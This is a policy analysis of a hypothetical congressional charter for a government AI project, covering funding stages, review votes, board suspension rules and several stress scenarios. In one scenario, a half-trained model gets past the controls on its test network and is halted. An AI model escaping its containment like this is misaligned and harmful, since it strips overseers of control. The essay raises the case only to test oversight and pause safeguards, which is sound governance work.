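### A five-year charter

Suppose Congress passes a $100 billion charter in 2027, covering fiscal 2028 to 2032. That averages $20 billion a year, about a sixth of what the government would spend at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. At least two companies would build models for the government at secure sites.

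| Purpose | Money | Available from | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure computing and tests | $30 billion | October 2027 | A five-member board is in place |
| Training large models | $50 billion | October 2029 | Congress approves by resolution |
| Operating them | $10 billion | October 2031 | Congress approves by resolution |
| Inspection | $5 billion | October 2027, for ten years | None |
| Pauses and closing | $5 billion | When needed | A suspension or a failed review vote |

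Before the 2029 vote, hired attackers must have failed to steal a test model, and independent estimators must have priced the next stage. Before the 2031 vote, a model must have passed a written test of ability and the board must have accepted its safety case. Both chambers must vote within 60 days of receiving the evidence. Any two board members can suspend training after a dangerous result or a theft, and four must agree to restart it. Training also stops if the board loses its quorum or the estimated cost rises by more than 25%.

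Five annual votes with a 10% risk in each would give the effort a 59% chance of surviving. Two review votes would probably each be riskier, since members would be voting on the project itself and not on a large spending package. At a 20% risk each, the chance would be 64%. The charter therefore adds little to the odds of survival, but if the effort ended, it would more likely be because of a decision about the project than because of a late budget.

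**A cost overrun.** In 2030 the estimate for training rises from $50 billion to $70 billion, or 40%. The managers can't sign new contracts until Congress approves the higher figure. If it refuses, they can train a smaller model with the money they have, and a smaller model is easier to use than a shorter tunnel. Judging by the Sentinel missile, Congress would more likely approve the increase. Sponsors could also avoid the limit by starting with a generous estimate, as Webb did for Apollo.

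Suppose a president who opposes the project takes office in January 2029. The first $30 billion has no expiry date, so the White House couldn't cancel what remains by letting it lapse at the end of a fiscal year. But the president could veto the 2029 resolution, and the training money would then never become available. A sponsor could prevent this by having the money released unless Congress voted to block it, but then deadlock in Congress would keep the project going even if it had become dangerous. A president who wanted to go faster might instead dismiss cautious board members. If the board lost its quorum, training would stop until the Senate confirmed replacements, though a friendly Senate might do that quickly.

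**A safety incident.** Suppose that in 2030 a half-trained model gets past the controls on its test network. A technician halts the run, and two board members keep it suspended. If the project owns $30 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over four years, they lose $3.75 billion in value during a six-month pause. The pause fund covers wages and suppliers' bills, so contractors have less reason to lobby for an early restart. Reports of Chinese progress could still put the board under great pressure to resume, but resuming takes four votes, so three members could not force it.

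The charter's main weakness is that the project's suppliers could keep training their own commercial models during the suspension. Some might stop voluntarily. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November 2026 and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. But a company can end such a pause whenever it likes. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, about a two-hundredth of the run that Berg and Ho thought a national project could manage. Without a similar limit on private laboratories, a suspension might only move the most dangerous work to laboratories that the board couldn't inspect.
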